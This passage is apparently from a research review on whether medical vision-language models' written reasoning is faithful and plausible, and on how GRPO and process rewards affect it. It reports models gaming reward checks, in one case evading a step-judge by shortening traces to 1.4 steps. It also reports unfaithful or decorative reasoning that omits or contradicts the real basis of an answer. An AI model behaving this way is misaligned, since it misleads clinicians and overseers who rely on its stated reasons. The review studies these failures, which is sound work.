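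Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, blame weak perception instead. They prompted seven existing models to answer medical image questions either directly or after reasoning step by step. All seven had higher average accuracy when they answered directly, by 1.4 to 14.3 points. Wu, Yang and colleagues suggest that the model first puts the image into words, and later steps rely on those words, including any mistakes.

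To test this, Wu and colleagues gave the models a box around the relevant region and a stronger model's description of the image. On SLAKE, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy with reasoning rose from 66.16% to 84.45%, about the same as its 84.35% when answering directly. But a good description can nearly reveal the answer. Even with this help, one medical model, Hulu-Med-7B, scored more than 10 points lower with reasoning than when answering directly.

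The training signal may also be a factor in Med-R1's case. When the model outputs only a single letter, each update acts almost entirely on the choice of letter. If the model also writes out its reasoning, the update acts on every word of the trace as well, including many that have little to do with the answer.

None of this shows that Med-R1's reasoning is unfaithful. If a mistaken description leads to a wrong answer, the description did influence the answer. Lai and colleagues compared models trained separately with and without written reasoning. Their result shows that a model can learn to answer these questions without writing any reasoning, but not whether a model that writes reasoning relies on it.

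To find out whether the stated reasoning produces the answer, researchers have to remove the reasoning from a model that normally writes it. *Think Before You Locate* (Dukre, Kolli and colleagues, 2026) does this with a 4-billion-parameter model that compares several medical images and draws a box around a target. The score is the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes as a percentage of the total area they cover. The model had learned from about 150,000 written explanations through SFT. In one test it had to answer without writing an explanation first, and in another it had to continue from an explanation written for a different task.

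| Task | SFT on answers only | SFT with reasoning | Same model, reasoning removed | Same model, mismatched reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight tasks | 71.39 | 74.96 | 72.02 | 62.77 |
| Finding a change between aligned images | 66.76 | 82.86 | 82.15 | 65.19 |
| Finding a change between unaligned images | 66.64 | 81.30 | 80.94 | 80.16 |
| Tracking an object | 58.27 | 64.77 | 55.26 | 46.74 |

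The model trained with reasoning was about 15 points better at finding changes than the one trained on answers alone, and it kept almost all of that lead when it couldn't write any reasoning. It may have learned from the explanations how to compare images without writing the comparison out. But in object tracking, removing the reasoning eliminated the lead, so a single model can depend on its reasoning in one task and hardly at all in another.

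The two SFT models also differed in batch size and in how Dukre and colleagues selected the final version, so the reasoning may not account for the whole lead. They ran these tests before applying GRPO, so the results don't measure the effect of a reward.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Removing the whole trace gives one comparison per question. Cutting it at many points also shows when the model settles on its answer. Yu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, built a measure called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) on this idea. Let the trace have $T$ tokens, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer if it has to answer after the first $k$ tokens. Then

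$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

Bernoulli($p$) stands for an event that happens with probability $p$. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. If a model gives B a probability of 0.9 throughout the trace, CIR is zero. If the probability is 0.3 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second, the divergence is about 0.2 in the first half and zero in the second, so CIR is about 0.1 (using natural logarithms).

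A low CIR means that the model could have given the same answer without most of the trace. It doesn't prove that the trace misdescribes how the model reached its answer. A radiologist may recognise an effusion at a glance and then correctly name the blurred corner as the reason. Likewise, a model could use a finding internally before writing it down.

Yu and colleagues also measured Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), which is about whether someone else could reach an answer from the trace. They delete the answer from the trace $t$ to get $t'$, then ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to answer twice. It sees the question $q$ along with the trace the first time and only the trace the second time:

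$$\text{SR} = \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(t') = \hat{y}(q,t')\big]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is GPT-4o-mini's answer, and SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. SR is closer to soundness than to faithfulness, because it depends on which answer the text supports, not on how the first model chose its answer. It is also lenient, since a trace that describes an enlarged heart the image doesn't show can still score 1 if it clearly points to an effusion.

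Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model, on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward for the answer. The reward had no consistent effect on CIR or SR. CIR fell on 19 kinds of puzzle and SR on 17, and CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. Puzzles that started with high CIR or SR tended to end with high values.

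They then trained the model to answer the same puzzles without reasoning. On puzzles where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the version without reasoning was about 5 points more accurate on average. On the other puzzles, the reasoning version was 18 points more accurate. Med-R1's results resemble those on the puzzles with low CIR and SR, but its CIR can't be inferred from its accuracy.

Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise both measures:

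- **A little SFT first.** They took eight puzzles with CIR and SR near zero and trained the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, an OpenAI model, leaving out the answers. After 64 examples and then reinforcement learning, CIR reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples. SR reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. With enough examples, accuracy also ended higher.
- **An added reward.** They added either CIR or SR to the reward for the answer. Raising one generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same.

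With an added CIR reward, a model could raise its score by committing to an answer later, without reasoning any better. The rise in SR is some evidence that this didn't happen. Yu and colleagues also checked that the SR reward hadn't simply taught the model to repeat the question in its trace.

These are text puzzles, such as rotating a grid of numbers. Many have intermediate results that a model can write down exactly, while a diagnosis from an image may depend on a pattern that is hard to put into words. An answer reward could therefore affect CIR quite differently in medicine.

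In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on text-only medical questions. They kept the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each trace and had the model continue. For nine of 11 models, at least one of the shortened traces led to the original answer in 64% to 93% of cases. This is a lenient test, since three quarters of a trace may already point clearly to the answer. Inserting errors into the traces barely changed accuracy.

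Xu and colleagues' headline figure comes from a different test, in which they changed a clinical detail in the question. In 72.9% of cases, the new trace didn't mention the changed detail and the answer stayed the same. For example, after "acute" became "chronic" in a question about mountain sickness, a model still wrote about the acute form and chose the same drug. This result, which they call decoupling, doesn't show that the trace and the answer are disconnected, because the model may have misread the question and then reached its answer through the reasoning it wrote.

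### Editing the reasoning

Changing one statement in the trace tests whether the answer follows from what the trace says. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, introduced such a test for medical image models, called CoT-Mediate. It works as follows:

1. The model looks at an image from VQA-RAD, writes its reasoning and answers the question.
2. GPT-4o-mini changes one clinical detail in that reasoning, such as the side, the size or the presence of a finding. It also states which answer the edited text implies.
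3. The model answers again with the same image and question, but with the edited reasoning.
4. The program checks whether the new answer is the one that the edit implies.

An edit is eligible only if it implies a different answer from the one the model gives with its original reasoning. The Mediation Faithfulness Score is then

$$\text{MFS} = \frac{\text{answers that change to the implied answer}}{\text{eligible edits}}$$

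Bhowal and Mahanta presented the edited text in two ways. In one version, they put it in place of the model's own reasoning, and the model only had to complete the answer. In the other, they included it in the prompt as outside evidence and told the model to base its answer on that evidence alone. The main results are for closed questions, most of them yes-or-no.

| | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
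| MFS, edit placed as the model's own words | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| MFS, edit shown as outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Answers changed by a rewording with the same meaning, as own words | 3.3% | 0.5% |

The low rates for harmless rewording show that the models were reacting to the clinical change and not merely to new text. When the prompt instead introduced the edited text as "Your own earlier finding", LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer in only 16.0% of cases. Telling a model that it wrote a text evidently does not have the same effect as putting the text where its own reasoning would go.

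Without the instruction to rely on the outside evidence, the share of MedGemma's answers that changed fell from 55.9% to 46.9%, while the share for LLaVA-Med hardly changed. Some of MedGemma's changes therefore came from following the instruction.

The kind of detail edited also made a large difference. When the edits were presented as the model's own words, changing whether a finding was present changed the answer in the way the edit implied in 86.0% of LLaVA-Med's cases and 74.3% of MedGemma's. Swapping left and right did so in only 17.2% and 47.4%. The left-right results come from just 29 and 38 cases, but confusing the sides could lead a doctor to treat the wrong one.

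Changing whether the reasoning says a finding is present can amount to changing the answer. If the question is "Is the heart enlarged?" and the reasoning is changed from "The heart is enlarged" to "The heart is not enlarged", the model can answer "no" by little more than repeating the text. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 10.7 words, and about 60% of its eligible edits concerned presence or absence. Without those edits, its score falls from 73.5% to about 55%, and MedGemma's falls from 61.6% to about 52%.

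Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a related problem in tests on text-only mathematics. When a worked solution ended with a statement of the answer, errors in its last third lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 points. Without that statement, the errors lowered accuracy by only 4 points. When the steps were correct but the stated answer was wrong, models with about seven billion parameters nearly always failed to give the right answer, while a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong answer only about 1% of the time. LLaVA-Med, with seven billion parameters, and MedGemma, with four billion, are closer in size to the smaller models. Bhowal and Mahanta removed the separate answer from the reasoning, but a finding that settles a yes-or-no question can have the same effect as a stated answer.

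The score can also be too low. The edits contradict the model's first description of the image, so a model that rechecks the image and keeps a correct answer gets a lower score. In the outside-evidence version, replacing the image with a grey one made both models change their answers more often, by 2.4 points for LLaVA-Med and 12.4 for MedGemma. Some of the unchanged answers therefore depended on the image. GPT-4o-mini labelled which answer each edit implied, and no clinicians checked the labels.

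### How the tested models learned

The scores of LLaVA-Med and MedGemma are weak evidence about answer-only rewards, because neither model is a clear example of that training. In *LLaVA-Med*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) trained the first version of their model in two supervised stages, first on 600,000 image captions and then on conversations about medical images that GPT-4 had written using only the captions and related text. Bhowal and Mahanta tested a later version, 1.5. If its developers kept the same approach, its high score shows that a model can follow its stated reasoning without reinforcement learning.

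According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google used reinforcement learning for all of MedGemma's training on images after pretraining, because it transferred better than SFT. The training followed the recipe for Gemma 3, Google's general model. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a mixture of rewards, including reward models trained on human feedback, the results of running code, and correct answers to mathematics problems. This mixture is much broader than Med-R1's reward for format and answer.

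MedGemma's reinforcement learning data also included 1,391 question-answer pairs from VQA-RAD, the dataset Bhowal and Mahanta used for their test. The model may have already learned the answers to some of the test questions, which could make it less likely to follow an edit. The two models also differ in size, architecture and training data, so the 12-point difference between their scores can't show whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning more or less faithful.

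### Contradictions and omissions

Some unfaithful traces can be identified without any intervention. If a trace supports A and the model answers B, the trace's conclusion didn't determine the answer. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) measured how often this happens in a model trained with GRPO on questions about the positions of objects in everyday images. The model was right 65.2% of the time on average, but a language model judged that 26.1% of its traces contradicted its answers. A trace that agrees with the answer can still be unfaithful, because the model may have chosen the answer first and then generated reasoning to support it.

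Training can also directly teach a model to give answers that contradict its reasoning. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this occasionally happens with their method, which trains the model to give the correct answer after its own reasoning.

Omissions are harder to detect. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) added misleading material to text-only medical questions. Simply stating a wrong answer influenced the models more than giving made-up evidence for it, but the models disclosed this influence least often. A model could therefore write an argument that affects its answer but leaves out the main reason for choosing it. Editing the argument would change the answer, so the trace would pass the test despite the omission.

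### Why the tests can disagree

Removing or shortening the reasoning tests whether the model needs the text to reach its answer, while editing the reasoning tests whether the text can change the answer. A model can reach the same answer without the reasoning and still change its answer when the reasoning is edited.

Suppose a model recognises the breathless patient's effusion directly from the X-ray and then writes, "The lower right corner is blurred." It still chooses B if the sentence is removed. It also chooses B if it has to answer after the first word, so its CIR is close to zero. But if a researcher changes the sentence to "Both lungs are clear", the model may follow the text instead of the image and switch to D. The removal and editing results are both accurate, because the model can choose B without the sentence but may still change its answer when the sentence is edited.

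Dukre and colleagues' results show this pattern within one model. Removing its reasoning lowered its score by 2.9 points, while replacing it with reasoning from another task lowered the score by 12.2. Part of the larger drop may come from irrelevant text confusing the model. Still, a model whose answers didn't depend on its reasoning would have lost no points in either test.

| Test | What it measures | How a result can mislead |
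|---|---|---|
| Train a version without reasoning | Whether a model can learn the task without writing its reasoning | It compares two models, and the version with reasoning may still rely on it |
| Remove or shorten one model's reasoning | Whether the model needs the text to reach its answer | The model may use the same reasons internally before writing them |
| Edit the reasoning | Whether the answer follows the text | The model may repeat a conclusion in the text, or rightly trust the image instead |

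Med-R1's higher accuracy without reasoning is therefore compatible with LLaVA-Med's high score for following edits, and a single model could show both results. For a doctor, the edit test comes closest to showing whether correcting a false finding in the trace would change the diagnosis. The removal test better shows whether the trace reveals how the model reached its diagnosis.

To isolate the effect of an answer reward, researchers would need to run these tests on the same medical model before and after GRPO, as Yu and colleagues did with puzzles. They would also need to train a comparison model on the same cases with SFT, because training on those cases could itself make the written reasoning less necessary.

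## Plausibility: how convincing but unsound explanations affect clinicians

Plausibility is how convincing a model's reasoning looks to the doctor reading it. In a clinic, the doctor sees a scan, a suggested diagnosis and some reasoning, and has to decide whether to believe the model. The doctor can't edit the reasoning trace or swap the image to see how the output changes.

### Where convincing text comes from

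An answer-only reward doesn't depend on how convincing the trace is. Medical VLMs learn to write fluently before GRPO begins, from medical text and often from example explanations, so a model can already write "The heart is enlarged, which points to heart failure" in the style of a radiology report. In the earlier group of six outputs for the breathless patient, GRPO reinforced every word of that invented finding because the output ended in the right letter.

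GRPO also discouraged equally fluent text in the outputs that ended in A or D. If right and wrong answers come with equally polished reasoning, the encouragement and discouragement of polish roughly cancel, and the drift penalty helps keep the style as it was. Training makes polished reasoning more common only if polished outputs are right more often than the rest. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's hard-to-read traces show that this kind of reward may do little to make reasoning readable.

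Training pushes the model towards plausibility itself when people or judge models score the text. Suppose all six outputs choose B, and a rater gives 5 points to three polished traces and 4 points to three plain ones. The polished traces get an advantage of +1 and the plain ones −1, even if one of the polished traces invents the enlarged heart. With an answer-only reward, all six advantages would be zero. A rater who checks every statement against the scan would reward soundness instead, so the effect depends on how much the rater checks.

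Both influences can affect the same model. For example, Google used reward models trained on human feedback for Gemma 3. A developer who starts from such a model and rewards only its answers will largely preserve a style that human ratings helped shape.

### A right diagnosis with a wrong reason

A wrong reason can misdirect treatment even when the diagnosis is right, as with the anaemia that a model attributed to the wrong vitamin deficiency. Pleural effusion, for example, has many causes. If the trace attributes the breathless patient's effusion to heart failure, a doctor who believes it may prescribe diuretics and delay testing the fluid for infection or cancer.

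Plausible reasoning can also hide a shortcut that will fail on other patients, as with the model that diagnosed effusion in everyone who was breathless.

Doctors are supposed to use the explanation to tell good advice from bad. This works only if wrong answers tend to come with less convincing reasons. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and 90% of its right answers but only 45% of its wrong ones come with a convincing trace. The chance that an answer with a convincing trace is right is then

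$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.45} \approx 0.89$$

Suppose a model's diagnoses are right 80% of the time, and 90% of both its right and wrong answers come with a convincing reasoning trace. After a doctor reads a convincing trace, the chance that the diagnosis is right is still 80%, but the doctor may feel more certain of it.

### Early experiments with X-rays

Doctors can follow wrong advice even when it contradicts the evidence in front of them, a tendency known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly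 when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested what explanations add to such advice. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each saw 80 X-rays with a suggested finding, which was right 70% of the time. The suggestion came with no explanation, a heat map of the image, a written explanation, or both. Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was.

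Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants' accuracy was 7.3 points lower with text alone than with text and a heat map. Explanations for wrong suggestions were most misleading when their facts were comparatively accurate. In those cases, text made participants about 10 points more likely to agree with the suggestion, compared with no explanation. True statements can therefore make a wrong conclusion more convincing even when they don't adequately support it.

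Participants were also more forgiving of errors in text than in heat maps. When the suggested diagnosis was right but the explanation was poor, their accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with a heat map, because they more often accepted the diagnosis despite the poor explanation.

On average, participants ranked the text explanations first and the heat maps last. They thought the heat-map model was 17% less accurate than the text model, although the same classifier made all the suggestions. The text model had learned to explain findings persuasively just by imitating radiology reports, without any reinforcement learning.

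### Language-model advice with deliberate errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

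Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered set scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of an error because half the cases in the altered set contained no errors. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 23 percentage points and top-diagnosis accuracy by about 29 points in the cases that contained them.

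NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It also didn't vary how convincing the explanations were.

### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

The closest evidence on reasoning traces comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave them 20 cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that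 led to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). The plain diagnosis and the list raised it by 5.0 and 2.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Convincing explanations therefore aren't always harmful, and doctors may do better with them than without them.

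Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists spotting errors better when they could follow the reasoning. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, counting only the top diagnosis for the list.

| GPT-4's advice | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
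| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses much more often than those who read a list, but no more often than those who saw a plain diagnosis, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them catch errors. Part of the step-by-step group's gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right 80% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with a plain diagnosis. On cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the list group scored 95.83% and the step-by-step group 94.02%.

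When the diagnosis was right, radiologists followed step-by-step advice at least as often with a wrong explanation (94.0%) as with a right one (90.8%), so their agreement did not indicate that the reasoning was sound. The experiment recorded only their diagnoses, so it can't show whether they missed the errors or noticed them and agreed with the diagnosis for their own reasons. The percentages are consistent with eight cases of each kind, so differences in difficulty could also have influenced the comparison.

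### Explanations with citations

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied a different way of making advice convincing. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own answer. They also judged whether each source supported the model's answer.

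Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model right, the physician switched to the right answer in 76.9% of cases if at least one source seemed to support the model's answer and 34.0% if none did. When the physician was right and the model wrong, apparent support lowered accuracy. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases without it, but in only 8 of 23 with it.

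The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random. Physicians who already found a wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to think the sources supported it. The result also concerns citations, which physicians can look up, whereas a reasoning trace may leave them nothing to check it against except the patient's image and records.

None of these experiments tested a model before and after GRPO, or showed some doctors a diagnosis with sound reasoning and others the same diagnosis with unsound reasoning. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that none of the studies it identified directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias. There is therefore much stronger evidence that doctors often follow wrong advice than that fluent language causes them to do so.

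### Automatic scores and specialists' judgements in infertility care

Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, compared GRPO with SFT using both automatic scores and specialists' judgements. Their models took written patient records as input, not images. They used SFT to train an eight-billion-parameter medical language model to write reasoning, a diagnosis and a treatment plan, with example reasoning written by ChatGPT-4o. They then trained a copy of this model further with GRPO on 1,678 samples, weighted towards rare and easily confused treatments.

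The GRPO reward scored four fields of the final answer and ignored the reasoning:

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{protocol}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dose}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{method}}$$

The fields were the type of infertility, the protocol for stimulating the ovaries, the starting hormone dose, and the method of assisted reproduction, such as in vitro fertilisation. The dose earned full credit if it was within 25 international units (IU) of the charted dose and half credit if it was within 50 IU.

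The automatic scores in the table cover 821 test cases, and the judgements of two specialists cover 100. The specialists didn't know which model had written each output.

| | SFT | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right type of infertility | 92.57% | 92.57% |
| Right method | 73.81% | 76.49% |
| Right protocol | 63.70% | 62.36% |
| Average error in dose | 43.88 IU | 44.94 IU |
| Specialists' rating of the reasoning (out of 5) | 4.17 | 4.08 |
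| Specialists' rating of the plan's feasibility (out of 5) | 4.21 | 4.09 |
| Specialists' judgements that found irrelevant or wrong content | 18.5% | 15% |
| Share of choices as the best of three responses | 51.2% | 26.2% |

Liu and colleagues call this an alignment paradox because GRPO had better automatic scores overall, while the specialists tended to prefer SFT. The evidence for both findings is weak. GRPO's average accuracy on the three categorical fields was only 0.45 points higher than SFT's, and it did slightly worse on two of the four fields that the reward scored. Neither GRPO's gain in choosing the method nor the specialists' lower ratings of it remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

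The specialists also disagreed. One preferred the SFT output to the GRPO output in 77.5% of cases and the other in 54%. Their weighted kappa was only 0.05, partly because nearly all ratings were between 3 and 5. The extra weight on difficult cases may also have affected the model's writing, so the study can't isolate the effect of the reward. The finding about irrelevant or wrong content, however, slightly favours GRPO.

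A reward based on the specialists' feasibility ratings would barely favour plans that match the charted dose. The SFT model's plans averaged 4.23 when the dose matched the chart exactly and 4.19 when it did not. For the GRPO model, the averages were 4.07 and 4.10. Choosing the charted protocol or method made little difference either. Liu and colleagues conclude that the specialists judged the coherence and good sense of the whole plan.

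The third response in the comparison was the plan that the patient's own doctors had charted, with reasoning that ChatGPT-4o drafted and specialists edited. It would have earned full marks because the charted plan was the answer key, but the specialists chose it as the best response only 22.6% of the time. They may sometimes have been right to prefer another response, since doctors can reasonably recommend different plans. Even so, specialist preference was quite a different measure from agreement with the key.

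### Reviewing the basis for advice

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, explains the four criteria for this exemption. One is that the software must enable health professionals to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on them. Another is that it must not analyse medical images. As the FDA interprets the law, a VLM that diagnoses from X-rays is therefore a medical device, however well it explains its answers. The review criterion can affect whether a tool is exempt only if the tool doesn't analyse images or similar signals, for example if it reads written records.

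Under the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14* text of July 2026, people overseeing a system classed as high-risk must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice lowered physicians' scores even though they had been trained to evaluate AI output critically.

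If a model's reasoning trace is unfaithful, a doctor who checks every line of it to understand the basis for a recommendation still has not reviewed what led the model to its answer.

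## Process rewards: scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Developers can reward good reasoning directly with a process reward, usually added to the reward for a correct answer. Reasoning that cites the invented enlarged heart would then score lower than reasoning that cites the real blurred corner, if the program or judge doing the scoring can tell them apart.

Process rewards differ mainly in what they compare the reasoning trace with, which can be a reference rationale, a judge's verdict on each step, a list of facts about the image, or several clinical goals at once. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model that scores only the trace, whether or not the answer is right.

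### Likeness to a reference rationale

Gulluk and Gevaert (2026), in *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision*, reward a trace for following a similar path to a reference rationale. They measure the similarity in three stages:

1. A small language model turns each step of both texts, including the final answer, into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings end up close together.
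2. A program matches the steps of the two texts using dynamic time warping. One step can match several in the other text, but the order must stay the same, and the first and last steps must match each other.
3. The program adds up the distances between matched steps and keeps the matching with the smallest total, $D$.

If the reference has $m$ steps, the reward is

$$R_{\text{likeness}} = \exp(-D/m)$$

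Suppose the reference for the breathless patient has three steps: the lower right corner is blurred, fluid causes such blurring, and the answer is B. The model writes "The corner is blurred, which indicates fluid" and then B. Its first sentence matches the first two reference steps, at distances of, say, 0.4 and 0.5, and its answer matches exactly. The total distance is 0.9, so the reward is exp(−0.3), or about 0.74, compared with 1 for a copy of the reference.

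Gulluk and Gevaert first trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the reference rationales with SFT and then compared three rewards. The table gives the average accuracy on six datasets.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO with a format reward | 59.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO with format and answer rewards | 65.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO with format, answer and likeness rewards | 68.9% |

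Adding the likeness reward raised accuracy on all six datasets, by 1.1 points (VQA-RAD) to 4.6 points (PathVQA and SLAKE). But part of this gain may have little to do with reasoning. The comparison includes the final answer as its last step, so an answer close to the right one earns some credit, whereas an exact-match reward gives it none.

The distance doesn't depend on the image either. "The heart is enlarged" and "The heart is not enlarged" share most of their words and may be close together, while a sound argument by elimination may be far from a reference that describes the blurred corner. Two VLMs proposed the reference steps, and DeepSeek-R1 discarded those it judged wrong. DeepSeek-R1 reads only text, so it could not compare the steps with the image.

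### Judged steps

Medical Reasoning-aware Policy Optimization (MRPO), the method in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, uses a judge instead. GPT-5-mini marks each sentence of the trace as valid (1) or invalid (0), and the reward for a trace of $K$ sentences is

$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_{\text{step},k} + R_{\text{length}}$$

The length term is zero for traces of 4 to 10 sentences and negative for shorter or longer ones. GRPO turns this total into one advantage, $A$, for the whole output. MRPO then changes the advantage of individual steps, but only if the answer reward is 0.6 or less, which counts as a wrong answer. In that case, the tokens of step $k$ get

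$$\hat{A}_k = \begin{cases} -\exp\left(1-\dfrac{k-1}{K-1}\right)|A| & \text{if the step is invalid}\\[2mm] +|A| & \text{if the step is valid}\end{cases}$$

In a five-step trace, the penalty for an invalid step falls from 2.72$|A|$ at the first step to 2.12$|A|$, 1.65$|A|$, 1.28$|A|$ and finally $|A|$ at the last. The table applies the formula to an invented trace that ends in the wrong answer, A (air around the lung). It assumes that $A$ is −1 and that the judge marks the steps as shown.

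| Step | Judge's mark | Standard GRPO | MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The right lung has collapsed." | Invalid | −1 | −2.72 |
| 2. "The lower right corner is blurred." | Valid | −1 | +1 |
| 3. "Escaped air causes this blurring." | Invalid | −1 | −1.65 |
| 4. "Fluid could also cause it." | Valid | −1 | +1 |
| 5. "Air around the lung is more likely." | Invalid | −1 | −1 |

MRPO thus addresses the credit assignment problem that GRPO has with an outcome reward. It encourages the accurate description of the corner even though the answer is wrong. It also protects sound reasoning when the answer check rejects a correct diagnosis because of its wording.

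The researchers trained four models of seven or eight billion parameters on 13,381 open-ended questions. On average across eight benchmarks, MRPO was 0.40 to 1.10 points more accurate than GRPO. Both methods' rewards included the judge's step marks, so the difference comes from adjusting individual steps rather than from adding a process reward.

The closest comparison with an answer-only reward is the *MedVLThinker* model, which Huang and colleagues also trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the five benchmarks that MRPO's training data did not cover, the untrained model averaged 22.28%, the *MedVLThinker* model 23.29%, GRPO with step marks 24.20% and MRPO 25.04%. The *MedVLThinker* model was trained on different questions, so the reward may not explain its lower score.

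The change is larger in the first-failure analysis. Among traces with an invalid step, the share whose first invalid step came early fell from 58.6% before training to 13.4% with MRPO. It fell to 21.6% with GRPO, so most of the improvement did not depend on the step penalties. These percentages exclude traces without invalid steps, so they don't show whether invalid steps became rarer overall.

GPT-5-mini supplied both the training reward and these grades. When GPT-5.4 graded the traces, the early shares were 19.4% for MRPO and 24.1% for GRPO. With Claude Haiku 4.5, they were 16.7% and 23.3%. MRPO's lead over GRPO shrank from 8.2 points to 4.7 with GPT-5.4 and 6.6 with Claude Haiku 4.5, which suggests that training partly fitted the model to GPT-5-mini's grading.

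The accuracy gain also depends on the form of the penalty. The researchers tried five forms on two of the models, with one training run for each.

| Penalty for invalid steps | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the step marks in the reward (GRPO) | 26.06% | 28.69% |
| Fixed deduction from the reward of each token | 24.68% | 27.05% |
| Same multiple of the advantage for every step | 24.16% | 25.19% |
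| Shrinks linearly towards the last step | 25.18% | 27.70% |
| Shrinks quadratically towards the last step | 25.05% | 27.35% |
| Shrinks exponentially (MRPO) | 26.79% | 29.09% |

The researchers conclude that penalising early errors more heavily helps, since all three penalties that shrink later in the trace beat the two that ignore position. But only the exponential one beat GRPO. With the fixed deduction, the model evaded the judge by shortening its traces to an average of 1.4 steps, which left few sentences to penalise.

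### Two weak points in MRPO

MRPO adjusts individual steps only when the answer is wrong. If the model invents an enlarged heart and still correctly chooses effusion, the tokens describing the enlarged heart get the same advantage as the rest of the output. The judge can mark that sentence invalid, but in a four-sentence trace this lowers the total reward by only a quarter of a point. If most of the other outputs give a wrong answer, the invented finding still gets a positive advantage.

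The researchers reasoned that small flaws in a successful trace had not prevented the right answer. When they also tested step adjustments for all outputs, average accuracy fell by 1.24 points on one model and 1.75 on the other. That comparison measured only accuracy, though, and a doctor can act on a false reason given with a correct diagnosis. Correcting such reasons might be worth a small loss of accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show whether the adjustments corrected them.

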